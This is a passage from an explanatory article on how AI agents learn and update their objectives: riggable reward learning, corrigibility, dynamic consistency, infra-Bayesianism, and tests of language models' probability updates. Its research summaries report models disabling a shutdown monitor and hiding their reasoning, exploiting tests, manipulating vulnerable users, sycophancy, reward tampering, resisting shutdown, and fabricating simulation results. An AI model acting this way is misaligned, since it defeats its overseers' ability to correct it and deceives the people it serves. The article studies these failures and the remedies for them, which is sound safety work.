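| Both "banker" | 3/2 × banker − 1/2 × doctor |
| Both "doctor" | 3/2 × doctor − 1/2 × banker |
| One of each | 1/2 × banker + 1/2 × doctor |

If the mother says "banker", the child is equally likely to be in the first or the third case, and the average of those two functions equals the banker function. The process is now formally about facts, but if both parents favour banking, success as a doctor counts against the child. For the chess game, the construction also needs environments in which the coin lands one way if the agent swaps and the other way if it doesn't. A learning process can be uninfluenceable in this technical sense without the agent learning what anyone wanted it to learn.

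### Giving up reward for certain

Unriggability does rule out one way of losing reward, called sacrificing reward with certainty. A policy does this if some other policy is sure to get more reward according to every reward function the agent might learn. Suppose the child knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", and asking her mother reduces her reward by 1.

| | Ask mother | Ask father |
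|---|---|---|
| Reward by the banker function | 9 | 10 |
| Reward by the doctor function | 0 | 1 |

She asks her mother, even though asking her father is better by both functions, because asking her mother makes the banker function the correct one, for a reward of 9, while asking her father makes the doctor function correct, for a reward of 1. The gridworld agent's pointless trip is another example, since going straight to the money would have been better by either function.

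Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable learning process never sacrifices reward with certainty. The agent can't make up for a worse outcome by moving to a reward function that scores it higher, because the average reward function is the same whatever the agent does. Conversely, they prove that for any riggable process, one can replace the reward functions, without changing how the agent learns, so that the best policy does sacrifice reward with certainty. An agent with a riggable process may therefore behave sensibly in tests only because of the rewards used there, so a designer who changes the rewards would have to test it again.

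### Learning what people would have said

To make any learning process uninfluenceable, a designer can have the agent learn what the process *would* have concluded if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. For each environment:

P(R | environment) = sum over complete histories h of P(h | default policy, environment) × P(R | h)

Armstrong and colleagues compare this to instructions in an envelope. An agent told to maximise whatever reward function somebody will write in the envelope an hour from now can write the function itself. If the instruction refers to what somebody would have written had nobody switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by forging a message, because the forgery is not evidence of what would otherwise have been there. In the gridworld, the default policy was to walk to the mother, so the counterfactual agent's objective was whatever she would say. It went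 to ask her only when it didn't already know her answer.

*'Indifference' Methods for Managing Agent Rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) also describes a version without a default policy, in which the agent treats an event it can affect as evidence about an underlying event it can't affect. For instance, the agent could treat an owner's answer today only as evidence of what the owner wanted last week.

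Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse both approaches using an example in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The user wants diamonds in a goal area, but the agent's program wrongly rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects the program, and stepping on certain squares changes what it rewards. The best policy for a standard agent is to make the program reward both rocks and diamonds, then collect both. An agent that treats the user's wishes as a hidden fact, and the user's corrections as evidence about it, visits the user and then gathers diamonds. A counterfactual agent whose default policy is to go to the user and stay there predicts the correction and also gathers diamonds.

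Everitt and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the only incentive either agent has to affect the user's feedback is to make it more informative. The main assumptions are that the feedback has no other effect on the world and that rewards don't depend on it directly. Even then, this incentive can be dangerous, since an agent might forcefully interrogate a user to find out what they want.

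The agent that treats the user's wishes as a hidden fact also needs a prior over those wishes and a likelihood for each kind of feedback. It never observes the wishes, so it can't learn this likelihood from experience, and the designer has to supply it. If the designer gets it wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. The counterfactual approach avoids this problem, because an agent can learn from experience how people respond and then predict how they would have responded under the default policy.

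The designer still has to choose that policy, and the choice determines whose answer counts. If the default in the gridworld had been to ask the father, the agent that asked him would have been right, and its value of 5.2 would have been its true reward. The designer also has to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" in advance, precisely enough for a program to apply them. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

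A counterfactual agent may ignore a real correction if nobody would have made it under the default policy. For example, if the default policy is to do nothing, nobody would have told the agent to stop blocking the fire exit, so it may ignore that instruction. This is the most serious drawback, because people often discover what they want by watching an agent get it wrong.

A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* raises a different objection. Suppose an agent is certain, whatever it does, that its reward function counts how often its teacher smiles. Its learning process is unriggable, but it still has a strong reason to give the teacher a drug that causes smiling. Making the learning process unriggable therefore doesn't protect people whose state of mind is part of the reward.

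### Accepting later corrections

A designer who expects to make corrections can instead try to give the agent no reason to resist them. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining uninfluenceable learning with an agent that plans as if its learning process will never change. Such an agent wouldn't try to stop the user from replacing that process.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) builds acceptance of corrections into the reward. The agent can refuse a correction without penalty. It predicts how much value each action would have under its original goal if it refused all corrections, and its reward for the action is that value plus a small bonus for accepting them. It receives this reward as soon as it chooses the action, and it doesn't care about later rewards.

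Suppose an agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching a target. If it takes the direct route, there is a 50% chance that somebody will ask it to shut down before it arrives. Taking a detour to press a button that blocks such requests reduces its reward by 1. The bonus is 0.1.

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accept requests | 5 | 10.1 |
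| Press button first, refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
| Press button first, accept requests | 9 | 9.1 |

With the original goal, the agent refuses to shut down, and if the designer forbids refusal, it presses the button. With the transformed goal, it takes the direct route and accepts a shutdown request. It has no reason to provoke a request, because it gets the bonus whether or not one arrives.

In Hudson's version of this gridworld, agents trained on the transformed goal usually behaved as intended, and those trained in other ways almost never did. Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. The models were warned that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed a plan to do this. Models that knew how to disable the monitor did so 73% of the time when told to pass the tests, but only 1% of the time when told to pursue the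 transformed version of that goal. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%, but they still tried to exploit the tests about 90% of the time. Since Hudson changed only the language models' instructions, their results don't show whether training a model on such a goal would make it adopt that goal.

Hudson's method leaves the agent's original goal in place until somebody corrects it. The agent gains nothing by seeking correction, so it waits, and it may do a lot of damage first. An uninfluenceable learner, by contrast, will ask about its goal if the answer is worth the effort. Anyone who controls the channel for corrections can also give Hudson's agent a worse goal.

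### Feedback that present systems can influence

A system can learn to manipulate its feedback without planning to, because training reinforces whatever earns good ratings. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on ratings from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. An evaluator who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss the manipulation.

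A milder case occurred in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their doubts and anger. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the behaviour to a combination of changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had looked good in tests with a small number of users, as one should expect if those tests measured the same approval that the training rewarded.

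Agents that learn after deployment face the problem more directly. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tests agents that learn from feedback after each task, in the simplest case a single bit that records whether the final state of a database is correct. The agent can't affect the standard of correctness, so the experiment is close to uninfluenceable learning. The paper lists a customer confirming that a problem is solved as one real equivalent, but an agent could get that confirmation by persuading the customer. If an agent can also edit its own software, any interference with its feedback may become permanent. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that such an agent keeps its modified components from one round to the next, so the damage can build up.

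A ban on all influence over feedback would be too strict, though. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies an assistant that helps a human whose preferences it doesn't fully know, and finds that the assistant sometimes has a reason to interfere with what the human observes. Interfering can help the human by conveying information that only the assistant has. In other cases, the human chooses by immediate reward alone, and the assistant's reason to interfere disappears if the human can tell it what they want.

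All the remedies so far assume there is a fact for the agent to discover about what the user wants or would have said. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. He initially values this at −100, but the first exposure turns him into a believer who values each later one at +100. Over three steps, a system that scores each moment by Bob's preferences at that moment gains 100 by converting him. Scoring every moment by his initial preferences avoids this, but if Bob already believed in conspiracies at the start, the system would keep him believing in them.

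Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such cases. Each either rewards some undesirable influence or is so cautious that the system may do nothing in many situations. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for systems that learn what each individual wants, but warns that these systems may gradually shift those wants towards whatever is commercially or politically valuable. An uninfluenceable process can't settle which of Bob's preferences should count, so the designer has to decide that before specifying what the agent should learn.

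## Checking that values before and after an observation fit together

An agent that plans ahead evaluates its plans using its present beliefs and objective. After an observation, it may evaluate them again using the beliefs and objective it has by then. If the two evaluations don't fit together, the agent will abandon its own plans or use resources to stop itself from learning. A temporally coherent agent will later want to carry out the plan it now judges best, whatever it observes.

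### One prior and one utility function

A specification is temporally coherent if a single prior, and a single utility function over complete histories, generate the agent's value at every step. The value V of an unfinished history h should be

V(h) = maximum over actions a of [sum over observations o of P(o | h, a) × V(h, then a, then o)]

Here P is the prior conditionalised on the history, and the value of a complete history is its utility. The current value is therefore the expected value after the next observation, if the agent takes the best action.

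The monitoring agent passes this test. Suppose again that an unrepaired fault costs £1,000 and a repair costs £120. After an alarm, the agent repairs the machine. After silence, it leaves the machine alone, which costs £1.06 on average. Its expected cost before the check is

0.0585 × £120 + 0.9415 × £1.06 ≈ £7.02 + £1.00 = £8.02

The agent gets the same figure if it evaluates the plan "repair only after an alarm" in advance, because both calculations use the same probabilities and costs. It will therefore have no reason to change the plan later.

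Economists call this property dynamic consistency. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) gives a version of the standard theorem, in which an agent that maximises expected utility before and after a signal, with the same utility function, is dynamically consistent if and only if its later beliefs follow by Bayes' rule from its own prior over states and signals. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, call dynamic consistency the primary justification for Bayesian updating. This justification requires only an agent that wants to stick to its plans, without the bookmaker used in Dutch book arguments.

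An agent with the wrong likelihoods can pass the test, just as it can avoid a guaranteed betting loss. An agent with a bad objective can also pass. The value formula for a reward-function learning process gives each complete history one score, so it is a utility function over histories. A child who rigs her career advice by asking the parent she knows will say "banker" is therefore temporally coherent. She passes the test because her earlier and later selves agree on the plan, and she will carry it out.

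### Paying to avoid free information

The same career rewards can produce a failure. A banker gets 10 if banking is right, a doctor gets 1 if medicine is right, and the wrong career earns 0. Suppose the child's parents agree, either answer is equally likely, and hearing the answer doesn't reduce her reward. The child scores every future by her current average reward function, which gives equal weight to the banker and doctor reward functions. But once she hears the answer, she will act on the reward function that matches it.

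If she doesn't hear her parents' answer, she becomes a banker, which is worth ½ × 10 = 5 by today's average. If she hears it, she is equally likely to become a banker, worth 5, or a doctor, worth ½ × 1 = 0.5. Hearing the answer is therefore worth 2.75 on average, which is 2.25 less than not hearing it, so she would give up as much as 2.25 to stop her parents from answering.

A coherent learner evaluates each possible future using the reward function it would learn in that future. Its expected value if it hears the answer is ½ × 10 + ½ × 1 = 5.5, so it would give up at most 0.5 in reward to hear it.

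The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information can't have negative expected value for an agent that conditionalises and maximises expected utility:

average over observations of (best expected utility given the observation) ≥ best expected utility without observing

This is because an informed agent could always ignore the observation and do what it would have done anyway. It gains whenever some observation would change its choice. Without the check, the monitoring agent would leave the machine alone at an expected cost of £10. The check reduces this to £8.02, so it is worth up to £1.98.

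Good's theorem assumes that the agent acts on the same utility function after observing, and that the observation only informs the agent. The incoherent child violates the first assumption. The gridworld agent violates the second, because it avoided parents who would both say "doctor" and whose answer would have changed its objective. That agent was temporally coherent, so an evaluator who sees an agent avoiding free information should check its learning process as well as its planning.

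A specification can also mix old and new values and remain coherent. Suppose that after hearing the answer, the child gives equal weight to her old average and the reward function her parents named. If they say "banker", her reward function is three-quarters banker and a quarter doctor, and banking is worth 7.5. If they say "doctor", the proportions are reversed, but banking is still the best choice, at 2.5 against 0.75 for medicine. The average of 7.5 and 2.5 is 5, which equals the value of staying ignorant. The mixture is coherent because a Bayesian who thought her parents were right three times in four would hold the same values, whereas the original child planned with one set of weights and acted on another.

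### Naive and sophisticated planning

An agent whose objective will change can either ignore the change when it plans or allow for it. Following Robert Strotz's 1955 work, economists call an agent that ignores the change naive and one that allows for it sophisticated. The child who pays for silence is sophisticated, because she foresees that she will obey the answer. A naive child would assume that she will become a banker whatever she hears.

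| How the child plans | Staying ignorant | Hearing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Uses today's average and expects to go on using it (naive) | 5 | 5 |
| Uses today's average but foresees the switch (sophisticated) | 5 | 2.75 |
| Uses the reward function she would learn in each future (coherent) | 5 | 5.5 |

In *Universal agents and utility functions*, Heinisch considers what happens to AIXI, the theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, if something can rewrite its utility function. Heinisch imagines a screen that shows the agent's current utility function, and describes three designs.

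- Agent 1 maximises the utility function on the screen now, and plans as if the screen will never change.
- Agent 2 predicts the changes and maximises the total of what it will score at each step, by whatever the screen shows at that step.
- Agent 3 maximises its score by the utility function that the screen will show at the end.

Agent 1 is dynamically inconsistent because it prepares for opportunities that it predictably won't take. A commenter on Heinisch's post gives an example in which an agent sends A or B twice, and something rewrites its payoffs between the two choices.

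| Messages sent | Original payoff | Payoff after the change |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 10 | −1 |
| A, then B | −1 | 10 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0 |
| B, then B | 1 | 1 |

Agent 1 sends A, expecting to send A again and get 10. By its second turn it has the new payoffs, so it sends B, and the result is worth −1 by its original payoffs. Another commenter proposes a fourth design, which keeps its current utility function but foresees that a later self will choose by a different one. This agent knows it will send B second, so it sends B first and gets 1 instead of −1. Its two selves still want different things, and it would give up as much as 9 to prevent the rewrite.

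Agents 2 and 3 pass the coherence test as long as the history includes what the screen showed, because each then has a single score for every complete history. But both can improve that score by changing the screen. Heinisch tests them on the Simpleton Gambit, devised by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, in which an agent gets maximal utility forever if it agrees to become a simpleton that always takes the same action. Agent 3 always accepts. Agent 2 accepts if the later gains outweigh the immediate loss, which they usually do if the agent has enough time to enjoy them. Heinisch prefers Agent 2 to the others, although its coherence does not protect it against this kind of offer.

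A moving planning horizon can make an agent inconsistent even if nobody changes its utility function. Suppose an account grows by £1 a day, and an agent counts only money that it withdraws by tomorrow. Each day it plans to withdraw the money tomorrow, and the next day it makes the same plan again, so it never withdraws anything. The standard version of AIXI also has a planning horizon that can move. A designer can avoid the problem by fixing the final date or by discounting later rewards at a constant rate.

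Everitt and colleagues apply the distinction between naive and sophisticated planning to agents that evaluate future outcomes with their current reward function. In their grid of rocks and diamonds, the program wrongly rewards rocks until the user corrects it. A sophisticated agent avoids the user to keep collecting rocks. A naive agent does not avoid the user or tamper with the program. After the correction it gathers diamonds as intended, though it may have to clear out rocks it has already moved into the goal area.

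Temporal incoherence can therefore be a deliberate choice. Everitt and colleagues recommend the sophisticated design if protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it, and the naive design otherwise. They also suggest that Q-learning may tend towards naive planning, and some variants of SARSA, a related training method, towards sophisticated planning. Their guarantee that a naive agent has no reason to influence its reward function holds only if the function doesn't affect the world directly. If other agents can read the function, for instance, an agent might change it to look more cooperative.

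Naive planning leads to poor preparation. The naive child won't pay anything to learn her parents' answer, and she may spend her savings on a banking course the day before they say "doctor". A coherent learner would wait, or choose a course useful for both careers.

### Worst-case agents and Ellsberg's urn

In these examples, the agent assigns a probability to everything it might observe. Some designers have no good basis for choosing those probabilities, so they give the agent a set of priors instead. The agent rates each plan by its lowest expected utility under any of these priors, then chooses the plan with the highest rating. Economists call this kind of uncertainty ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty.

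Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn is the standard example. An urn contains 120 balls, of which 40 are red and 80 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. In the version Hanany and Klibanoff analyse, with the colours renamed here, the agent considers anything from 30 to 50 black balls possible.

Suppose the agent can choose between a bet that pays 1 on black or yellow and one that pays 1 on red or yellow. "Black or yellow" wins with probability 2/3 whatever the mixture. "Red or yellow" wins with probability 7/12 in the worst case, when there are only 30 yellow balls. The agent prefers "black or yellow".

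Now suppose the agent is told whether the drawn ball is yellow before it chooses between red and black. A yellow ball pays 1 whichever colour the agent chooses, so its plan should be to choose black if the ball isn't yellow. But when the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, it usually updates by conditionalising each prior in the set separately. The probability of black is then between 3/7 and 5/9, and the probability of red between 4/9 and 4/7. Red has the better worst case, at 4/9 against 3/7, so the agent switches to red.

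Switching is worse by the agent's original standard, because an agent that always switches wins on red or yellow, which guarantees only 7/12 instead of 2/3. A sophisticated worst-case agent would foresee this and pay up to 1/12 not to hear whether the ball was yellow. Good's theorem doesn't apply to such an agent, because it doesn't maximise expected utility under a single prior.

When an agent updates each prior separately, every possible observation can lower the worst-case value of a bet. Suppose an urn contains blue and green balls in unknown proportions, and a bet on one draw and a fair coin toss pays 1 on heads with a blue ball or tails with a green one. Whatever the proportions, the bet wins half the time. Once the coin lands heads, it wins only if the ball is blue, and in the worst case the urn has no blue balls. The same reasoning applies to green balls if the coin lands tails. The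 worst-case value therefore falls from 1/2 to 0 whichever way the coin lands, even though the agent already knew it would land heads or tails.

### Keeping the value of excluded branches

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision for agents whose hypotheses may all be wrong, has an update rule designed to prevent these reversals. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor and Vanessa start by noting that a set of updated probabilities doesn't contain enough information, because the agent also needs to remember how much value each prior assigned to the possibilities now excluded.

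Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, state the rule in a form that a program can apply. Each prior carries a number called an offset, which starts at 0. When the agent makes an observation, it does the following for every prior:

1. It keeps the probabilities of the possibilities that fit the observation, without yet scaling them up.
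2. It adds to the offset the expected utility that its plan would have earned in the excluded possibilities, under that prior.

To evaluate an action, the agent adds the action's expected utility under each prior's remaining probabilities to the offset, and takes the lowest total. It then rescales all the totals in the same way, which doesn't affect its choice.

In Ellsberg's urn, let b be the prior probability of black, which is between 1/4 and 5/12. Yellow has probability 2/3 − b and pays 1, so the offset after "not yellow" is 2/3 − b. The total for betting on black is b + (2/3 − b) = 2/3 under every prior. The total for betting on red is 1/3 + (2/3 − b) = 1 − b, which is lowest at b = 5/12, where it equals 7/12.

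| | Bet on black | Bet on red |
|---|---|---|
| Before the draw | 2/3 | 7/12 |
| After "not yellow", each prior updated separately | 3/7 | 4/9 |
| After "not yellow", with the offset | 2/3 | 7/12 |

The agent sticks to its plan because it is still comparing the same two numbers. The offset also keeps the value of the bet on the coin and the ball stable. After heads, the remaining branch is worth half the probability of blue and the offset is half the probability of green, so the total is still 1/2.

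Here, combining values from before and after an observation restores coherence because each prior weights the two parts by its own probabilities. For a Bayesian agent with a single prior, the excluded branches add the same constant to the value of every action, so the agent can forget them and the rule reduces to conditionalisation. A worst-case agent must remember them to work out which prior is worst.

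Aryal and colleagues built an agent that uses this rule and compared it with classical reinforcement learning agents in an environment with Knightian uncertainty. In the worst case, its reward fell short of the best possible by less than theirs did. The agent handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state, so it demonstrates the rule but is not ready for complex environments.

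### The consequentialist objection

Many decision theorists think a choice should depend only on outcomes that are still possible. They call this principle consequentialism, a word that has a different meaning in ethics. Once the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, it will never collect anything on yellow, so it seems odd for its choice between red and black to depend on what yellow would have paid. Yet the agent bets on black if yellow would have paid 1, and on red if yellow would have paid nothing, which makes the offset 0.

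Diffractor and Vanessa give a more striking example of this dependence. An agent sees how a fair coin lands, then says "heads" or "tails". In one possible environment, it gets 1 for naming the side that landed and 0 otherwise. In the other, it gets 0.5 after tails whatever it says, but after heads it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent assigns no probabilities to the two environments.

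| If the agent would have said this after tails | Worst case of saying "heads" after heads | Worst case of saying "tails" after heads |
|---|---|---|
| "Tails" | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| "Heads" | 0.25 | 0 |

The agent's best answer after heads depends on what it would have said after tails. An agent that ignored the tails branch would find both answers equally good, because each has a worst case of 0.

Better posteriors can't always reconcile consequentialism with the original plan. In Ellsberg's urn, an agent that gave red and black a probability of exactly 1/2 after "not yellow" would be willing to follow the plan whatever yellow paid. Hanany and Klibanoff show that this fails if the agent has a third option, a hedge that pays 19/36 on either red or black. The hedge isn't the best plan in advance, whether or not yellow pays. To reject it after "not yellow", the agent needs a probability of at least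 19/36 for black if yellow would have paid, and at least 19/36 for red if it wouldn't have. No single belief gives both, because the two probabilities would add up to more than 1. Hanany and Klibanoff instead conditionalise only some of the priors, chosen to fit the plan and the options available. In an agent built from separate modules, the module that chooses actions therefore needs the offset or the plan as well as the updated beliefs.

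There are ways to keep consequentialism, but each has a drawback. Gul and Pesendorfer (2018) survey several in *Evaluating Ambiguous Random Variables and Updating by Proxy*. Marciano Siniscalchi's agents plan in the sophisticated way, so they may pay to avoid information. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider restrict what the agent can observe to cases where no conflict arises, which is little help to an agent that chooses its own observations. Gul and Pesendorfer propose a different update rule. Under this rule, the possible observations can't all be bad news, but the agent cares about the order in which it learns things. It values the bet on the coin and the ball more highly if it will see the ball first, even if it has no decision to make in between.

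Dominiak, Duersch and Lefort (2012), in *A dynamic Ellsberg urn experiment*, found that more subjects followed consequentialism than dynamic consistency, especially among those who disliked ambiguity. *Testing dynamic consistency and consequentialism under ambiguity* reports that most subjects who were neutral about ambiguity satisfied both principles, while most who disliked it followed consequentialism and reversed their plans. These results help predict how people will react to information, but they don't show which principle an artificial agent should follow.

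The right choice for a designer depends on whether the agent needs a guarantee for the whole plan. If the agent must win at least two-thirds of its bets over a whole deployment, whatever the urn contains, only sticking to black guarantees this. An agent that switches to red would win 75% of the time if the urn held 50 yellow balls, but only 58% if it held 30. If nobody needs a guarantee for the whole plan, there is much less reason to base the agent's choice on the excluded branch.

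A worst-case plan can also look unreasonable once the data arrive. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) suggests checking a plan by finding the least favourable prior that justifies it, updating that prior on the data, and judging whether the result is credible. For example, the plan to bet on black is best if there are 50 black balls and 30 yellow ones. If records from similar urns made that mixture very unlikely, the designer should question the plan. The paper finds that some rules designed to minimise worst-case regret fail this check in realistic problems, such as choosing between medical treatments. A designer who can defend a single prior can avoid the conflict by using it.

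### Counterfactual mugging

Even an agent with a single prior can face a conflict between the best plan and the best act. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* describes an honest and reliable predictor called Omega that tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. The agent hears about the game only after the coin has landed tails.

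| | Pay | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Value before the toss | ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 | $0 |
| Value after tails | −$100 | $0 |

The agent abandons the plan that was best beforehand, even though its probabilities are correct, it conditionalises on tails, and its utility function hasn't changed. The theorem linking dynamic consistency to Bayes' rule doesn't apply, because it assumes that what the agent does after one observation has no effect on what happens after another. In Nesov's game, the payment after heads depends on the agent's whole policy, and the probability P(o | h, a) in the coherence test can't represent that dependence.

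If the agent had known about the game beforehand, it could have committed itself to paying. Nesov suggests a contract to pay somebody else $1,000 if it refuses Omega, so that after tails, paying Omega would be cheaper than refusing. If the game repeats, the agent has an ordinary reason to pay. The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* points out that paying now makes the agent more likely to receive $10,000 in a later round. The conflict remains only if the agent plays once and had no chance to commit itself.

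An updateless agent pays, because it follows the policy that was best under its prior. The infra-Bayesian rule can give the same answer if the offset depends on the policy. Paying has a remaining value of −$50 and an offset of $5,000 from the heads branch, while refusing has 0 for both. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* calculates an expected loss of 0.5 for paying and 0.99 for refusing, on a scale where receiving $10,000 is a loss of 0 and handing over $100 is a loss of 1. An agent refuses if it follows causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes, or evidential decision theory, which also counts what the action is evidence for.

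The argument against paying is that the agent already knows it lost the coin toss, so paying would make it $100 poorer with nothing in return. An agent that cares only about what will actually happen to it has no reason to pay, even if it agrees that being the sort of agent that pays would have been a good bet before the toss.

A symmetric version of the game is harder to dismiss. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid after the other result. An agent that always pays ends up $9,900 richer whichever way the coin lands. An agent that reasons afresh after seeing the result thinks its $100 buys nothing, so it refuses either way and gets nothing. Always paying is better in both outcomes, so bad luck can't explain why the updating agent does worse.

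Perfect predictors don't exist, but Aryal and colleagues point to ordinary situations with the same structure, such as human drivers anticipating how an autonomous car will behave. These drivers respond to the car's general policy as well as to its latest move. The designer chooses that policy before any encounter, like somebody who can still sign Nesov's contract. If the agent's reputation or source code will influence how others treat it, the designer should compare whole policies, even if the best policy sometimes requires an act that looks bad at the time.

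The result of the comparison depends on the prior over which predictors the agent will meet. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagines a second predictor, No-mega, that gives $10,000 to any agent that would refuse Omega. If the agent meets No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying Omega has an expected value of (1 − p) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing has an expected value of p × $10,000, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. Before building in a commitment to pay, a designer therefore needs some evidence about which kinds of predictor the agent will meet.

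## Testing whether language models update correctly

Unlike a specified agent, a language model has no written list of probabilities to inspect, so an evaluator has to elicit its credences. The evaluator can then check whether they are consistent with one another, whether they change in a predictable direction, and how far they are from a posterior calculated by Bayes' rule.

### Eliciting a model's credences

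The obvious way to measure a model's credence is to ask it for a number between 0 and 1. The other common method uses token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. An evaluator can ask a yes-or-no question and read off the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". If these are 0.60 and 0.20, with the rest on other tokens, rescaling them to sum to 1 gives a credence of 0.75 in "Yes".

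Token probabilities are a suitable measure of confidence for a model that answers immediately. They are less suitable for a reasoning model, because once it has written out its working and a conclusion, the next token will mostly repeat that conclusion, whatever doubts came earlier. In one experiment, Filbry and colleagues used token probabilities for models without reasoning and stated numbers for models with it.

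A model's stated credence may differ from the one that guides its decisions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) compares models' stated credences with their decisions and finds that the decisions reflect information missing from the stated credences, though the gap is small for the strongest models.

A model's activations can also contain more information than its statements. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss play games with hidden information, such as a version of poker. They trained simple statistical predictors, called linear probes, to read the hidden facts from the models' activations. In four of the five tasks, the probes were more accurate than the models' statements. However, a model may not use all the information that a probe can find in its activations.

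### Coherence between answers

Filbry and colleagues looked for Dutch books against three models, using questions from a forecasting benchmark. They wrote ten scenarios for each of three rules: the probabilities of an event and its negation must sum to 1, an event can't be less probable than a narrower event it includes, and two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability.

When each question came in a separate chat, more than half the scenarios produced a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, gave a 35% probability that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% probability that it would not. A bookmaker could sell Gemini £1 bets on both for a total of £1.23 and pay out only £1. Gemini also gave a higher probability to Russia controlling at least 75% of Donbass than to Russia controlling at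 least 70%.

When the questions came one after another in the same chat, the failure rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. The models could see their earlier answers, so after giving 35% to a blockade, Gemini only had to subtract. The stronger models can therefore apply the rules of probability, but they don't have stable credences across chats. An agent that works across many chats needs a written record of its credences to stay consistent.

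Small random variations don't explain a total of 123%, but some of the failures in separate chats are probably noise. The experimenters used a setting that makes answers vary at random, and they counted any discrepancy, however small. A model that answered 30% or 35% with equal probability would fail half the time even if the two questions were identical. One pair of supposedly equivalent questions also differs in meaning, since a court can "block" a rule temporarily without "striking it down".

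### Comparing a model with the correct posterior

A model can have coherent credences and still respond poorly to the evidence. To measure this, Filbry and colleagues built ProteinWorld, a set of invented worlds, each with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The prompt gives the model a prior and states how likely each class is to produce each result, so there is one correct posterior.

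In an example with four classes, the model starts with equal credences and is given a measurement of −1.47. The likelihood of this value is 0.354 for the first class, 0.012 for the second and practically 0 for the others. The correct credence in the first class is therefore 0.354 / (0.354 + 0.012), or 0.967. Gemma 4 31B, answering without reasoning, gave 0.643. It picked the right class and excluded the right two, but its credence implied odds of less than 2 to 1 when the evidence supported 29 to 1. With reasoning, it wrote out the calculation and reached 0.967.

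The full test produced the same pattern. None of the five models tested without reasoning stayed close to the correct posterior for more than a few experiments. Filbry and colleagues also let the models choose their own experiments and compared them with a program that updated exactly and chose the most informative experiment each time. By the end, every model's credence in the true class was at least 30 percentage points below the program's.

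The gap was at least as large in Twenty Questions, where the models had to identify an animal. Nobody can write down the correct posterior over all animals, so the experimenters calculated a posterior for each model from its own answers to single questions, such as whether a given animal swims. This tests only internal consistency. A model that wrongly answered that penguins can't swim could still pass if its updates were consistent with that answer.

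Reasoning removed most of these errors. In the simple version of ProteinWorld, the reasoning models' posteriors were nearly exact after any number of experiments, and Gemma 4 31B identified proteins as well as the exact program did. In Twenty Questions, Gemma stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The remaining errors in ProteinWorld were arithmetic mistakes or answers cut off before the model finished. The models also rechecked correct answers for thousands of tokens, which would use a lot of compute in an agent that updates often.

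The hard version has no formula for the likelihoods, so they have to be estimated by simulation. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's posteriors for one example after two experiments.

| Protein class | Correct posterior | Reasoning only | Told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
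| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

Using reasoning alone, without running code, Gemini correctly determined that it needed a simulation, described running one, and reported made-up results. When the experimenters told it not to simulate, it used rough approximations and gave a credence of 0 to two possibilities that had not been ruled out. When it could run code, it wrote a correct simulation, and its posterior matched the right one to within about the sampling error. With code, it did as well as the exact program over the whole test.

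The prompt in ProteinWorld supplies every likelihood, so the test measures how well a model calculates with them. An agent reading a news report or the output of a failed software test has to estimate the likelihoods itself, and these results don't show that it will get them right.

### The Martingale Score

If nobody can calculate the correct posterior, an evaluator can still test the martingale property. He and colleagues do this by fitting a straight line to many belief changes:

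change in credence = M × starting credence + constant + error

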